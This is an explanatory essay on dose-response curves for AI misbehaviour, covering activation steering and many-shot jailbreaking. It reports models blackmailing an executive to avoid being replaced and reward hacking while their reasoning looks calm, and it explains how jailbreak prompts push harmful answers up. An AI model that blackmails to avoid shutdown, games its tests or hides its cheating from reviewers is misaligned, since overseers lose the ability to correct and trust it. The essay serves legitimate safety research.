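# Do dangerous AI behaviours appear at a threshold or rise smoothly?

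## What would it mean for misbehaviour to have a threshold?

A dose-response curve plots the size of an effect against the amount of whatever causes it. Toxicologists draw these curves for poisons, pharmacologists draw them for drugs, and AI safety researchers now draw them for language models. The dose is the amount of some push towards misbehaviour: how far the researcher has shifted the model's internal state, how many bad examples the prompt contains, how much pressure the model is under, how often an attacker tries, or what share of the training data is harmful. The response is how often, or how strongly, the model then misbehaves, for example by explaining how to commit fraud or by deceiving the person it works for.

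The main question also comes from toxicology, where researchers disagree about whether harmful substances have a threshold. Zhang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2014), in *Molecular Signaling Network Motifs Provide a Mechanistic Basis for Cellular Threshold Responses*, define a threshold as a dose below which the adverse response does not increase and above which it does. Similarly, a language model might misbehave only when pushed past a certain point, or every extra bit of push might add some risk, however small. A steep rise does not by itself show a threshold, because a curve can climb very fast without there being any dose at which the climb begins. Loose use of the word can blur this distinction. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses "threshold" for the strength of an internal push at which a judge's average score for the model's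 first attempts is 30 out of 100. Any curve that passes through 30 has such a point, whether or not it has a threshold in the toxicological sense.

Whether a behaviour has a threshold matters most to someone deciding whether to release a model, who has to predict its behaviour in deployment from test results. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, hold that most evaluations give limited evidence of how often undesired behaviour will occur in deployment. This is partly a matter of scale, since Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions a day for deployed models. If a behaviour has a true threshold and ordinary use stays under it, a clean test is strong evidence that the behaviour won't occur in ordinary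 use. If the rate only shrinks at low doses, a model can pass the test and still fail once in a million queries, which is a thousand times a day at a billion queries a day. If the rate rises steeply just past the tested doses, a somewhat longer prompt may make a rare failure common. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, warn that behaviour "might suddenly and dramatically change" once context or steering passes some level.

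### From activations to behaviour

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It represents each token of the text so far as a list of numbers, with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. These numbers are the model's activations. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to the numbers already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream.

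Because the stream is a sum, researchers can steer a model by adding a vector to it. They usually build this steering vector by comparing activations on text that shows a trait with activations on text that does not. They multiply the vector by a number, called the steering strength, before adding it to the stream. Later layers then process the new total as usual.

At the top of the stack a last set of weights, the unembedding, converts the stream at the final position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

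p(token j) = exp(z_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k / τ)

Here z_j is the logit of token j, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which the operator sets and which is 1 in the standard case. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

A model whose weights never change still misbehaves only some of the time because its words are sampled at random, and one unusual word early on can change the rest of the answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions, with no trick phrasing, to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always took its most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each question instead, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the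 questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

A single answer is either harmful or not, but the probability that a fixed prompt produces a harmful answer can take any value from 0 to 1. Jones and colleagues call this the prompt's elicitation probability, and they find many prompts for which it is above zero but below 1%.

Because an exponential is never zero, the formula gives every token, and so every finite piece of text, a nonzero probability in exact arithmetic. A model sampled this way therefore cannot have the strictest kind of threshold, below which there is no chance of misbehaviour. Operators can create real zeros by discarding improbable tokens or always taking the most probable one, but those zeros come from the rule for picking tokens. A threshold in the toxicologist's sense is still possible, where the rate of misbehaviour stays at its zero-dose baseline up to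 some dose and departs from it at higher doses.

### Log-odds, and why the scale matters

Take a model that must answer yes or no, where yes is the bad answer. With only two options and a temperature of 1, the softmax formula reduces to

log( p / (1 − p) ) = z_yes − z_no

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the bad answer, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it occurs to the probability that it does not. Log-odds of 0 mean even chances, negative values mean that the bad answer is less likely than not, and there is no upper or lower limit. If L is the log-odds, the probability of the bad answer is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−L)).

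Now suppose each unit of dose d adds the same amount to the log-odds, so that L = b + a·d. The probability then follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat close to 0%, steepest at 50% and nearly flat again close to 100%. It passes 50% at the crossover point, d = −b/a. Steering might produce roughly this linear relationship, because adding a vector to the stream and then multiplying by the unembedding changes every logit in proportion to the steering strength. That holds exactly only if the vector is added at the very end and skips the normalisation step that real models apply there, so it is only a reason to check whether the log-odds are linear in dose.

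Bigelow and colleagues checked this by asking Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements typical of, for example, a psychopathic character, and reading the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model. Within a limited range of steering strengths, the log-odds changed linearly with strength and the probability followed a sigmoid. They fitted these curves to averages over many questions with one-word answers, which is quite different from testing an agent on a long task.

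What one extra unit of log-odds does to the rate depends entirely on where the rate started:

| | Rare behaviour | Behaviour near the crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −7 to −6 | −0.5 to +0.5 |
| Probability | 0.09% to 0.25% | 38% to 62% |
| Change in percentage points | 0.16 | 24 |
| Rate multiplied by | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Extra failures per million runs | about 1,560 | about 245,000 |

The push is the same in both columns. On a graph of percentages, the left-hand change is too small to see and the right-hand change looks like a jump. On a graph of ratios, the left-hand change looks larger, because the rare behaviour has nearly tripled while the common one has less than doubled. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same model changed suddenly without either being wrong.

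The low end of the sigmoid is especially easy to misread. There, each one-unit step multiplies the rate by nearly the same factor, so the rate grows almost exponentially, but from such a small base that the growth is hard to see for a long while. Starting from 0.09%, the rate reaches 50% after seven steps but is still under 5% after four. Someone who stopped measuring after four steps might well report that a threshold lies a little further on.

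The horizontal axis can mislead too. Plotting a response against the logarithm of the dose stretches out the low doses and squeezes the high doses together, so a curve that rises from the first unit can look flat at first and then appear to rise suddenly.

### The candidate shapes

In a **straight-line** response, r = r₀ + k·d, where r₀ is the baseline, k the slope and d the dose. Every unit of dose adds the same amount, starting with the first. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted lines to the response of Llama-3.1-8B as steering along five moral themes increased, and each line accounted for at least 90% of the variation. A probability cannot keep rising along a line, because it cannot exceed 100%. The middle of a sigmoid is also close to straight. Bigelow and colleagues' sigmoids, for example, look linear for steering strengths between −1 and 1. A good straight-line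 fit over a narrow range is therefore weak evidence about the response outside that range.

A **sigmoid** follows the formula above, where a sets how steep the curve is. Going from 10% to 90% means a rise of 4.4 in log-odds, which takes 4.4/a units of dose. Biologists use a related measure, the Hill coefficient, which compares the dose that gives 90% of the maximum response with the dose that gives 10%. *Ultrasensitive response motifs* uses a reference curve with a coefficient of 1, which needs an 81-fold increase in dose to go from 10% to 90%; with a coefficient of 4, a threefold increase is enough. The curve stays continuous however high the coefficient goes, so making it steeper never produces a threshold.

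With a **true threshold**, the response stays at r₀ for every dose up to some d* and rises only above it. The rise may begin with a kink, as in a hockey stick, or with a jump to a higher level. Both fit the definition, though people tend to picture the jump. A kink followed by a gentle slope is much less alarming than a steep sigmoid.

Under a **power law**, the response above baseline is c·d^k, where d is the dose. Doubling the dose multiplies this response by 2^k from any starting dose, so no dose is special, and the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Each further unit adds less than the one before if k is below 1, and more if k is above 1. The law can apply to the log-odds of a behaviour rather than its probability. In the model of Bigelow and colleagues, examples in the prompt add an amount to the log-odds that grows as a power of their number, with an exponent below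 1, and the probability is still a sigmoid function of the log-odds.

**Rise and fall.** The response climbs to a peak and then declines, often because the model stops producing sensible text. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered a single model along five traits. The effects on autonomy and deference grew with steering strength up to a point, then dropped sharply. For eagerness to use tools, middling strengths made performance worse, while high strengths produced a new, stable behaviour. The response can also fall without the model breaking down. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved for a simplified model that most individual tokens become more likely as steering strengthens, then less likely, because the few tokens that steering boosts most eventually take all the probability.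 The total probability of the target concept's tokens keeps rising along an S-shaped curve.

**Hysteresis** means that the response at a given dose depends on whether the dose rose or fell to reach it. It usually occurs because the system has two stable states at the same dose. *Ultrasensitivity and bistability in covalent-modification cycles with positive autoregulation* (Jeynes-Smith and Araujo, 2021) contrasts this with a response that is only steep. Once such a system has switched, the dose must fall well below the level that triggered the switch to reset it, and some systems never reset. Researchers can test for hysteresis by raising the dose step by step and then lowering it, starting each step from the state in which the previous one ended. A language model's weights do not change during a conversation, but its text accumulates. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) found one harmless behaviour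 that continued after the push ended, and traced its persistence to the words already written.

### Three things that can change smoothly

"Misbehaviour rises smoothly" can be a claim about an internal quantity such as a logit, about the probability of the behaviour, or about the action the model takes. Writers often confuse these claims, but one can be true when another is false.

Lowering the sampling temperature can turn a gradual change in logits into a sudden change in behaviour. The log-odds between two tokens are (z₁ − z₂)/τ, so halving the temperature τ doubles the steepness of the probability curve without changing the model. As τ approaches zero, the sigmoid becomes a vertical step and the software always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding. If the difference between the two logits then moves from −0.01 to +0.01, the answer changes from always no to always yes,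 and someone looking only at the model's actions sees a jump even though the logits have barely changed.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports an experiment that steered a model towards a kind of response labelled "derail". It used greedy decoding, so each prompt either derailed or did not at any given steering strength, and the curve for a single prompt could only move in steps. The average over the 50 test prompts can still rise gradually if different prompts flip at different strengths. In toxicology, the *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* likewise treats a straight-line response in a population of people or animals as compatible with a threshold in every individual. A smooth average is therefore poor evidence about any one prompt, and a scoring rule can separately add or remove jumps.

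Averages can also hide how individual responses are distributed. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, most responses were either on topic or completely derailed, so an average score of 30 reflected a mixture of the two, and hardly any individual response scored near 30.

The probability of a behaviour can also change without any visible change in how often it occurs. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that steering can make a concept's tokens many times more probable yet still too improbable to turn up in a sample. The measured rate then stays constant until the tokens become likely enough to appear, so the behaviour seems to start suddenly.

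### Telling zero from nearly zero

That last case illustrates a general limit. Suppose the true rates at two neighbouring doses are 0.09% and 0.25%, as in the table, and a researcher runs the model 100 times at each. There is about a 71% chance that the researcher will see no failures at either dose and plot a flat line at zero, even though the true rate nearly triples. Even 1,000 runs at the lower dose would show no failures about 40% of the time.

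More runs can detect rarer misbehaviour, but no number of runs can rule it out. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each question from Olmo-3-7B and still found no harmful answer to 82% of their questions. The model may answer some of those questions harmfully once in 20,000 tries and others once in a trillion, but the count is zero for both. A count of zero does put an upper limit on the rate, but that limit is always above zero.

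In toxicology, the *Guidance on the assessment of the biological relevance of data*, a European food-safety document, states that experiment can never prove the absence of an effect, and concludes that a true threshold in the mathematical sense is not possible. Zhang and colleagues show that the same data points can fit three different curves: one that rises slightly from the start, one that is flat up to a threshold, and one that dips before it rises. They conclude that the main evidence for a threshold has to come from knowing of a mechanism that absorbs small disturbances completely and fails only under large ones. For a language model, that means examining how a push changes the activations as well as counting bad answers.

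## What happens as a steering vector is made stronger?

Steering is the easiest intervention to study because the researcher sets its strength directly and can analyse its effect with fairly simple mathematics. Theory and experiment mostly agree that behaviour changes gradually, starting at low strengths. They also agree that strong enough steering makes the model write nonsense, which can make it look safe if researchers count only harmful answers.

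### Building the vector and setting the dose

Most researchers build steering vectors by a method called difference of means. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use it for traits such as evil, joy and lying. For each trait, they collect 500 texts that show it and 500 that do not, run each text through the model and record the activations at one layer. They then average the activations over all the tokens and texts in each set, which gives one list of numbers per set. The steering vector is the list for the texts that show the trait minus the list for the texts that do not.

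Suppose a model's residual stream held only two numbers. If the activations at one layer average (3, 1) for the evil texts and (1, 1) for the ordinary texts, the steering vector is the difference, (2, 0). Adding it at strength 2 at the same layer changes a new prompt's activations from (0.5, 4) to (4.5, 4). At strength −2 they become (−3.5, 4), which pushes the model away from the trait.

The vector captures every difference between the two sets, including ones the researcher did not intend. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, tried to limit this when they built vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each emotion, then subtracted the average activations over all emotions from the average for each one. They also removed the directions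 along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text, since these had little to do with emotion.

Steering strength has no natural unit. The same multiplier makes a proportionally larger change in a model with small activations than in one with large activations. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, use strengths from 1 to 20, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues go up to 200, but we can't tell from these numbers alone how strongly each model was steered. Sofroniew and colleagues instead express strength relative to the typical size of the activations at the steered layer, and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* does the same when comparing models. Without such a conversion, we can compare the shapes of two experiments' curves but not the strengths at which effects appear.

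### Why most words rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a model simple enough to solve exactly. A concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts. Each context (the text so far) concerns a single concept, whose tokens are more likely there than in other contexts. The model stores one list of numbers for each context and converts it directly into logits, without a stack of layers. They also assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data.

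Under these assumptions, steering has a simple effect on each token z:

p_α(z) ∝ p₀(z) · exp(α · M(z))

Here p₀ is the probability without steering, α is the steering strength, and ∝ means that the values must still be rescaled to add up to 1. M(z) measures how strongly the token z is associated with the concept. It is the token's average log-probability in contexts that show the concept, minus its average in the comparison contexts. M is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

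In a made-up example with two evil words, "nasty" has an M of 1 and starts at 0.5%, while "deadly" has an M of 3 and starts at 0.05%. Every other word has an M of 0.

| Steering strength | "Nasty" | "Deadly" | Both evil words | Log-odds of an evil word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.55% | −5.2 |
| 1 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 2.3% | −3.7 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 16.4% | 19.4% | −1.4 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 78.7% | 80.7% | +1.4 |
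| 4 | 0.3% | 98.5% | 98.8% | +4.4 |

As steering gets stronger, "nasty" becomes six times as likely, then falls below its original probability. A token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of all the tokens the model might write next, and stronger steering keeps raising that average. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally, with tokens outside the target concept peaking at lower steering strengths than tokens inside it.

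The concept's total probability keeps rising as the steering vector is made stronger, so this model cannot have a threshold. It could easily seem to have one, because the first unit of strength adds less than two percentage points and the third adds 61. But the first unit already makes evil words four times as likely.

The curve is S-shaped, but it is not exactly the sigmoid defined earlier. In the table, the log-odds rise by 1.5 in the first step and by 3.0 in the last, because "deadly" gradually takes over from "nasty". Extrapolating the log-odds in a straight line from the first step would predict about 9% at strength 2, less than half the true figure.

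### What steering costs

Pushing a model towards one concept also disturbs everything else it does. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure this damage by cross-entropy, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the words that come next in real text. They prove that cross-entropy rises with the square of the steering strength when the strength is close to zero, so doubling a small push roughly quadruples the damage. Training has already brought cross-entropy close to a minimum, so a small push in either direction, even away from evil, raises it slightly.

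Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, start from different assumptions and find a similar imbalance: behaviour shifts linearly with steering strength, while helpfulness falls quadratically. They score behaviour as B, the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so that it runs from −1 to +1. If steering cleanly separates the two kinds of answer at the model's last layer, then

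B ≥ tanh(k·d + arctanh(B₀))

where d is the steering strength, B₀ is the score without steering and k depends on the model and the vector. In terms of log-odds, this guarantees that the log-odds of an aligned answer rise by at least 2k for each unit of strength. The guarantee is thus an exact sigmoid, and "linearly" describes only its middle. Wolf and colleagues point out that a model which starts very close to −1 needs a bigger push before it reaches the linear part.

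Helpfulness here means the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. Wolf and colleagues treat the effect of steering on such questions as random noise in the logits. A little noise is about as likely to raise the probability of the correct answer as to lower it, so the first-order effects cancel and the loss of helpfulness grows roughly with the square of the vector's strength. The change in behaviour is roughly proportional to the strength. Within the range where both approximations hold, a vector a tenth as strong produces a tenth of the change in behaviour and a hundredth of the loss of helpfulness.

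This helps developers who steer models towards safety, but it also means that steering the other way can make a model behave much worse while it remains nearly as capable. Wolf and colleagues tested both directions on versions of Llama 2 13B, steering the pretrained model away from harmful and racist answers and the safety-trained chat model towards them. In every case, a strength of 2.5 was enough to change which kind of answer was more common, with only a moderate loss of accuracy on knowledge questions. The measured curves had the predicted tanh shape, but the theory predicted their steepness poorly. Fitting the curves gave values of k from 0.5 to 3, whereas separate measurements of the model's activations had suggested 0.1 to 0.4.

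Neither quadratic law applies to very strong steering. Real models rescale their activations to a standard size before using them, so a very large steering vector outweighs everything else in the residual stream. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits then approach fixed values that depend on the vector but not on the prompt. The damage levels off because strengthening the vector further barely changes the logits.

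### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on twelve concepts and eleven models, the largest of which had 8 billion parameters. The results were clearest for cross-entropy. On a million tokens of web text, steering in either direction made every model's predictions worse, and the damage levelled off at high strengths.

The curves for whole concepts were messier. At each strength the researchers sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts, and another model, Gemma 3 12B, judged whether the concept was present. Most of the curves they show in detail are roughly S-shaped. Over the wider set of models, concepts and layers, they describe the prediction as "more often true than false". The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, and they were worst when steering at early layers. At some strengths the most likely next token was a punctuation mark, and the text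 became incoherent.

As Gemma 3 1B was steered more strongly towards evil, the share of answers judged evil rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from answers with words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil. Most of that rise went away once the researchers gave the judge examples of what should not count. The judge's mistake had therefore looked like a response to weak steering, which is where one would look for a threshold.

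The original judging rule was also very lenient at high steering strengths, because it accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. At strength 200, the most likely next words under "evil" steering included "murderous", "terror" and "deadly". A model that could only repeat such words would get the top score for evil but could not help anyone commit a crime. These tests support the claim that stronger steering makes a concept steadily more present in the text, which is weaker than the claim that it makes harmful behaviour steadily more common.

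### Why a short stretch of a sigmoid looks straight

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports some of the most linear responses to steering. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B rate items from a moral questionnaire on a five-point scale and calculated its average rating from the token probabilities. When they steered with the vectors for care, fairness and sanctity, a straight line explained more than 97% of the variation in the ratings. Each unit of steering strength moved the care rating by 0.24 points, the loyalty rating by 0.08 and the authority rating by 0.04.

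The design of the experiment favoured straight lines, though. It used only seven doses, none larger than 20% of the typical size of the activations. The authors had a good reason for this cap, since no model they checked lost more than 2.25 percentage points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, at doses within it, while one model lost 5.2 at 40%. They also chose which layer to steer by fitting a line at every layer, discarding those with an R² below 0.9 and taking the steepest of the rest. At least one layer qualified in 68 of the 70 combinations of 14 models and five themes. This is weaker evidence of a linear response than it sounds, because each combination had many layers that could qualify (Llama-3.1-8B has 32).

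A high R² also does little to distinguish a line from a sigmoid. Suppose the true response is an exact sigmoid and a researcher samples it at seven doses spaced like the ones above:

| Log-odds over the range tested | Probability over the range | R² of the best straight line |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to +1 | 27% to 73% | 0.999 |
| −2 to +2 | 12% to 88% | 0.991 |
| −4 to +4 | 2% to 98% | 0.94 |
| −7 to −5 | 0.09% to 0.67% | 0.91 |

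Every row would pass the 0.9 test, including the third, which covers nearly the whole S-curve. The last row is the worrying one because it describes a rare behaviour. If the researcher extended that line to the dose where the log-odds reach −2, it would predict a rate of 1.4%, but the true rate there is 12%.

The fits for care, fairness and sanctity count against one kind of threshold, in which ratings stay flat until the push reaches 5% of activation size in either direction and then follow a straight line. That pattern would have given an R² of about 0.93. A narrower flat stretch, or one on only one side of zero, could still have given an R² above 0.97.

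A straight line fits more naturally when the response is a difference between two logits, which has no upper or lower limit. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) uses the slope of such a line to measure how well a vector works. The slope is negative when the vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

### When a falling rate means a broken model

With stronger steering and a stricter judge, scores for the target behaviour rise and then fall. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from talking like a pirate to deceiving the user. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the target behaviour, coherence and relevance to the question. The behaviour scores peaked at low to moderate strengths. Coherence and relevance fell as steering got stronger and were close to zero at the highest strengths.

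Bas and Novak report that, as steering strength increased, misaligned behaviours such as deception and manipulation peaked lower and faded earlier than personas such as the pirate. This ranking seems unreliable, because they report the same pattern for personality traits, yet in their comparison of steering with prompting, personality traits average 90.8 and personas only 67.1. The rise and fall is better supported, since it appears in all five of their categories. Their lowest strength was 1, so their results show little about how the response begins.

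They also found that the gap between the two sets of example texts did not predict how well a vector would work (correlation −0.05). Nobody could have predicted the useful range of strengths from the vector beforehand. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples could be used at higher strengths before quality collapsed.

A little arithmetic explains the turn. Let c be the share of outputs that are coherent and q the share of coherent outputs that misbehave. If gibberish never counts as misbehaviour, then

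overall rate of misbehaviour = c × q

Stronger steering can raise q while lowering c. Their product then rises before falling, even if the coherent outputs behave steadily worse.

A small experiment on blackmail shows how misleading this can be. One researcher had Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, play an office assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that an executive is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in about two-thirds of runs. The researcher then built a vector from 20 pairs of sentences and added it at layer 16. Each pair described the same situation, once desperately and once calmly.

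| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Coherent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (strongly calm) | 0% | 73% |
| −1 (calm) | 13% | 100% |
| 0 | 67% | 100% |
| +1 (desperate) | 80% | 80% |
| +2 (strongly desperate) | 0% | 7% |
| Random vectors of size 2 | 0% | 0% |

When the model was steered toward desperation at +2, it never blackmailed, but only 7% of its outputs were coherent, so the zero is almost no evidence of what a working model would do in that state. The result at +1 is also worse than it looks. If gibberish cannot count as blackmail, then every coherent output at +1 was blackmail, compared with two-thirds of them at 0.

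The zero blackmail rate at −2 is much better evidence of a real change in behaviour. At that strength, 73% of the 15 runs, or 11, produced coherent outputs. If the true blackmail rate among coherent outputs were still two-thirds, the chance of seeing none in 11 would be about 1 in 177,000.

The experiment was small, with 15 to 20 runs per condition. At 15 runs, the rise from 67% to 80% is from ten cases to twelve, which could easily be luck, but the fall from 67% to 13% is from ten cases to two, which would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. The researcher did not try random vectors at strength 1, so perhaps any push of that size would have reduced blackmail somewhat. The perfect coherence at −1 makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The researcher also tested no strengths between 0 and 1 in either direction, so the data cannot show whether blackmail rates change at a threshold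 or gradually.

The same researcher found a second false success. Shortly before the model acted, a different direction in its activations predicted whether it would blackmail. Deleting this direction from every layer cut blackmail to zero, but it also reduced every output to the same few junk tokens, repeated until the software cut the text off. Adding or subtracting the direction hardly affected the blackmail rate. A drop in misbehaviour under strong steering is therefore weak evidence that the steering worked, unless it is reported with a coherence score and, ideally, a comparison with random vectors of the same size.

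### Evidence from larger models

The models in the experiments above had at most 13 billion parameters, except for some in the moral-foundations work. Sofroniew and colleagues tested a far more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and report that its emotion vectors affect how often it blackmails, flatters users or games its tests (reward hacking). The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that steering towards desperation raised reward hacking and steering towards calm lowered it. In some cases the steered model cheated while its written reasoning stayed methodical and composed, so someone reading that reasoning would have seen no sign of the steering.

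In one experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and turned its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. They used only one strength, half the typical size of the activations. The results therefore show the direction of each vector's effect, but not whether the effect grew smoothly up to that strength or appeared at a threshold below it.

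*Gemotions* attempted to replicate the blackmail results on Gemma 4 31B, but the model blackmailed in 86% of runs without steering, which left little room for steering to increase the rate. The rate was 82% with added calm, 89% with added desperation and 91% with calm subtracted, which is the order one would expect from the smaller Gemma. Going from 86% to 91% adds about 0.5 to the log-odds, and the same increase would take a behaviour from 50% to 62%. It would also take several hundred runs per condition to reliably tell 86% from 91%.

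### Recovery at intermediate strengths

Steered models sometimes partly recover from the steering while they are still writing. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, researchers steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability and steered it towards body positions, it began with standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. A judge gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

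Restarts improved the answer in 3.8% of steered responses from Llama-3.3-70B and in under 1% of those from each of the four smaller models. None of the 7,892 unsteered responses contained any restart.

The researchers then varied the strength over ten levels and found that successful restarts were most common at intermediate strengths. When steering is weak, the model has nothing to correct, and when it is very strong, the model is too incoherent to correct anything. The peak rate is poorly measured because it was only 1.0% of roughly 226 responses, or about two. It was lower than 3.8% because this experiment applied the same strength to every vector, which was too strong for some and too weak for others.

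These restarts could not create a true threshold. They come after the answer has gone off topic, and they remove only part of the effect. The corrected explanation of probability, for example, still mentioned Snell's law, which belongs to optics. They are also rare, and at 3.8% they could lower the middle of a dose-response curve by a few points at most. Successful restarts rose to 14.8%, however, when the researchers added a line to the prompt telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic.

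The judge counted only restarts that the model put into words. If models also correct small pushes silently, the result would be a flat stretch at low doses, which this experiment would have missed. The experiment also steered towards irrelevant topics rather than harmful ones, so it does not show whether a model pushed towards deception would recover in the same way.

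## What happens as examples of bad behaviour accumulate in the prompt?

Steering requires access to a model's activations, but anyone who can write a long prompt can give a model examples. Language models pick up patterns from their prompts and continue them without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. If the prompt repeatedly shows an assistant behaving badly, bad behaviour is the pattern to continue, and the dose can be measured by the number of examples.

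In most experiments the probability of misbehaviour rises smoothly with the number of examples, and an equation based on Bayes' theorem predicts much of the curve. The evidence is weakest for the first few examples, where a threshold would most likely be.

### The power law of 2024

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.0. When they sampled Claude 2.0's answers to harmful requests, five examples had no effect, while 256 consistently produced harmful answers. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), says harmful answers become more likely once the number of examples goes "beyond a certain point", which sounds like a threshold.

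The researchers also recorded the log-probability that each model gave to particular harmful answers. This can reveal changes in answers that are too rare to turn up in a sample. On every task they tried, the results followed a power law:

−(average log-probability of the harmful answer) = C·N^(−α) + K

Here N is the number of examples, and C, α and K are constants fitted to the data. If K is 0 and α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples halves the left-hand side, so the new probability is the square root of the old one. An answer with a probability of one in a million after one example would reach 0.1% after 4 examples, 3% after 16, 18% after 64 and 42% after 256. Someone who sampled 100 answers at each step would probably not see this answer until 16 examples and might report a threshold there, although its probability would already have risen more than ten-thousandfold.

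This law cannot rule out a threshold in the first few examples, because the measured curves followed it only once there were enough examples. When K is 0 or above, the formula also gives a probability of zero with no examples, which cannot be right for a model that samples its words. An average of log-probabilities also differs from an average rate. If one request gets a harmful answer 50% of the time and another 0.01% of the time, the average rate is 25%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.7%.

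Harmless tasks, such as trivia questions, followed the same kind of curve. Anil and colleagues take this as evidence that the harmful behaviour comes from ordinary in-context learning. If so, the behaviour would be hard to remove without making models worse at learning from examples in general. Larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples.

Anil and colleagues found that standard safety training made harmful answers less likely at the start but didn't reduce the exponent. Training specifically against these prompts also failed to prevent harmful answers once the prompts were long enough. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, replicated the power law on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 48 examples, but they disagree about the effect of safety training. They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 conversations, some of which showed it recovering from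 such a prompt, and the curve became much flatter. For insults, the slope on logarithmic axes went from −0.013 to +0.001, which is almost level.

Prompt length might explain part of the disagreement. Llama's context window in these experiments was 8,192 tokens, while Anil and colleagues used prompts of up to about 70,000 tokens. On one dataset, Ackerman and Panickssery project that the fine-tuned model would fail at around 256 examples, which would require a prompt about four times as long as Llama's window.

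### Examples as evidence

Bigelow and colleagues offer an explanation of these curves that also covers steering. They treat the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses about the text: that the speaker has a certain persona, such as a psychopathic one, or that the speaker does not. Bayes' theorem then gives

log-odds after the examples = log-odds before + log[ P(examples | persona) / P(examples | no persona) ]

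The last term is the evidence. If the examples were independent and equally strong evidence, this term would grow in proportion to N. Earlier measurements suggest slower growth, because the model predicts each new example better than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the n-th example contributes A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1. The first N contributions add up to roughly γ·N^(1−α), where γ = A/(1 − α). When α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples only doubles the evidence.

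A plausible reason for the discount is that the fiftieth statement from a psychopathic character is mostly predictable from the first forty-nine. However, Bigelow and colleagues added the discount to match the data, and Bayes' theorem does not require it.

Steering fits into the same equation if the persona corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. Adding a vector along that direction changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains, so it acts like a change in the model's starting assumption. The full equation is

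log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

where m is the steering strength, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples. For a behaviour that safety training has suppressed, b is well below zero. The probability is again the sigmoid of the log-odds. At the crossover point the log-odds are zero, so solving for N gives the number of examples needed to reach it:

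N* = [ −(a·m + b) / γ ]^(1/(1−α))

In an invented case with b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds without steering are √N − 6. The first column below shows a·m, the amount steering adds to the log-odds.

| Steering adds | No examples | 16 examples | 36 examples | 64 examples | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.03% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 64 examples |
| 0 | 0.2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 36 examples |
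| +2 | 2% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 16 examples |
| +4 | 12% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% | 4 examples |

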